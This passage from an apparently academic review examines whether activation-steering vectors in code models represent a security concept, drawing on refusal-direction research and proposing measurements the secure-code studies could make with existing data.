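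For our question, strong output alignment may even count against calling a direction a security concept. As with the question mark in SQL queries, the vector may only promote particular tokens, such as `SHA256` over `SHA1`. Researchers could check this at the first token where a secure and an insecure program differ. With $\mathbf{u}_{\text{sec}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{ins}}$ for the rows of $U$ that belong to the two tokens, the direct push towards the secure token is roughly

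$$a = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{sec}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{ins}})\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

If $a$ is large for every repair that the vector improves, the vector may work just by promoting a list of tokens. If $a$ is small but steering still works, later layers must be turning the same vector into different repairs, which is closer to what "security concept" implies.

### Refusal and the single-direction claim

Refusal is the most studied behaviour for which researchers have claimed a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues argued that one direction largely determines whether a chat model declines a request. Billa studied a refusal direction in a small Llama model, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. In the first few layers, the direction separated the two with 65% to 88% accuracy, but moving activations along it had no useful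 effect. In the second half of the network, it separated them better, and moving activations along it also affected the answers.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several independent directions that affect refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reported that models use one direction to represent whether a request is harmful and another to represent whether to refuse it. These findings are compatible with the 2024 steering results, because one direction can be enough to change a behaviour without being the only one involved. CrypSteer's success with one vector therefore doesn't show that its models have only one security direction.

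Harmfulness and refusal are confounded. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two kinds of request contains both properties. Separating them requires requests with only one of the properties, such as harmless questions that a model refuses anyway.

Recognising insecure code and writing secure code could be separate in the same way. The vectors behind SCS-Code and CrypSteer come from code that the model has already read, so they may not represent what it will write. A repair task, in which a user pastes in a vulnerable program and asks for a corrected one, would distinguish between them. At the end of the prompt, the model has read insecure code but is about to write a secure version. If the activation at that point lies towards the insecure end of the direction, the direction probably tracks the code in the prompt, whereas if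 it lies towards the secure end, the direction more likely tracks the code the model is about to write.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions may not have independent effects, because later layers can make them interact. The near-zero cosine similarity between SCS-Code's security and correctness vectors on Llama 3.1 therefore doesn't imply that steering with one leaves the other property unchanged.

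### Measurements the secure-code studies could make now

The secure-code researchers already had to compute activations to build their vectors, so several of these measurements would need little more than arithmetic:

| Measurement | Existing data | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between differences | Program pairs from SCS-Code, CrypSteer and DuoSteer | None, if the activations were saved |
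| Separation index $d'$ | The same pairs, with some held out for scoring | None, if the activations were saved |
| Variation due to the flaw and to the language | CrypSteer's 12,000 repair vectors | None |
| Agreement at the end of the prompt | DuoSteer's prompts with and without security hints | One run of the model per prompt |
| Direct push towards secure tokens | CrypSteer's closely matched pairs | One multiplication per pair |
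| Share of tasks that steering makes worse | Programs from CrypSteer's 200 test prompts | None |

Measuring agreement at the end of the prompt requires different data from the first two measurements, because the model's activations at the last prompt token are identical when a secure and an insecure program follow the same prompt. DuoSteer's hints change the prompt itself, so these activations can differ.

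The separation index would be most useful on pairs that differ in something other than security. Wendlinger and colleagues have pairs of working and buggy programs, and Yan and Yao have safe programs, some correct and some incorrect. If the security vector separates correct programs from incorrect ones nearly as well as it separates secure programs from insecure ones, it contains a good deal of correctness. A $d'$ near zero would be evidence that it doesn't, provided some other direction can separate the same pairs on held-out examples.

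The share of tasks that get worse is easy to misread because CrypSteer's tests used only 30 programs per prompt. Suppose that steering Llama 3.1 raised the true rate of secure decisions from 62% to 77% on every prompt. About 10% of the prompts would look worse from random variation alone. If Qwen2.5-Coder gained its average of 5 points on every prompt, about a third would look worse, the same share that Braun and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. Lu and colleagues could avoid this sampling noise by using the DuoSteer study's margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers a fixed secure program to a fixed insecure one, and checking how steering changes it for each pair.
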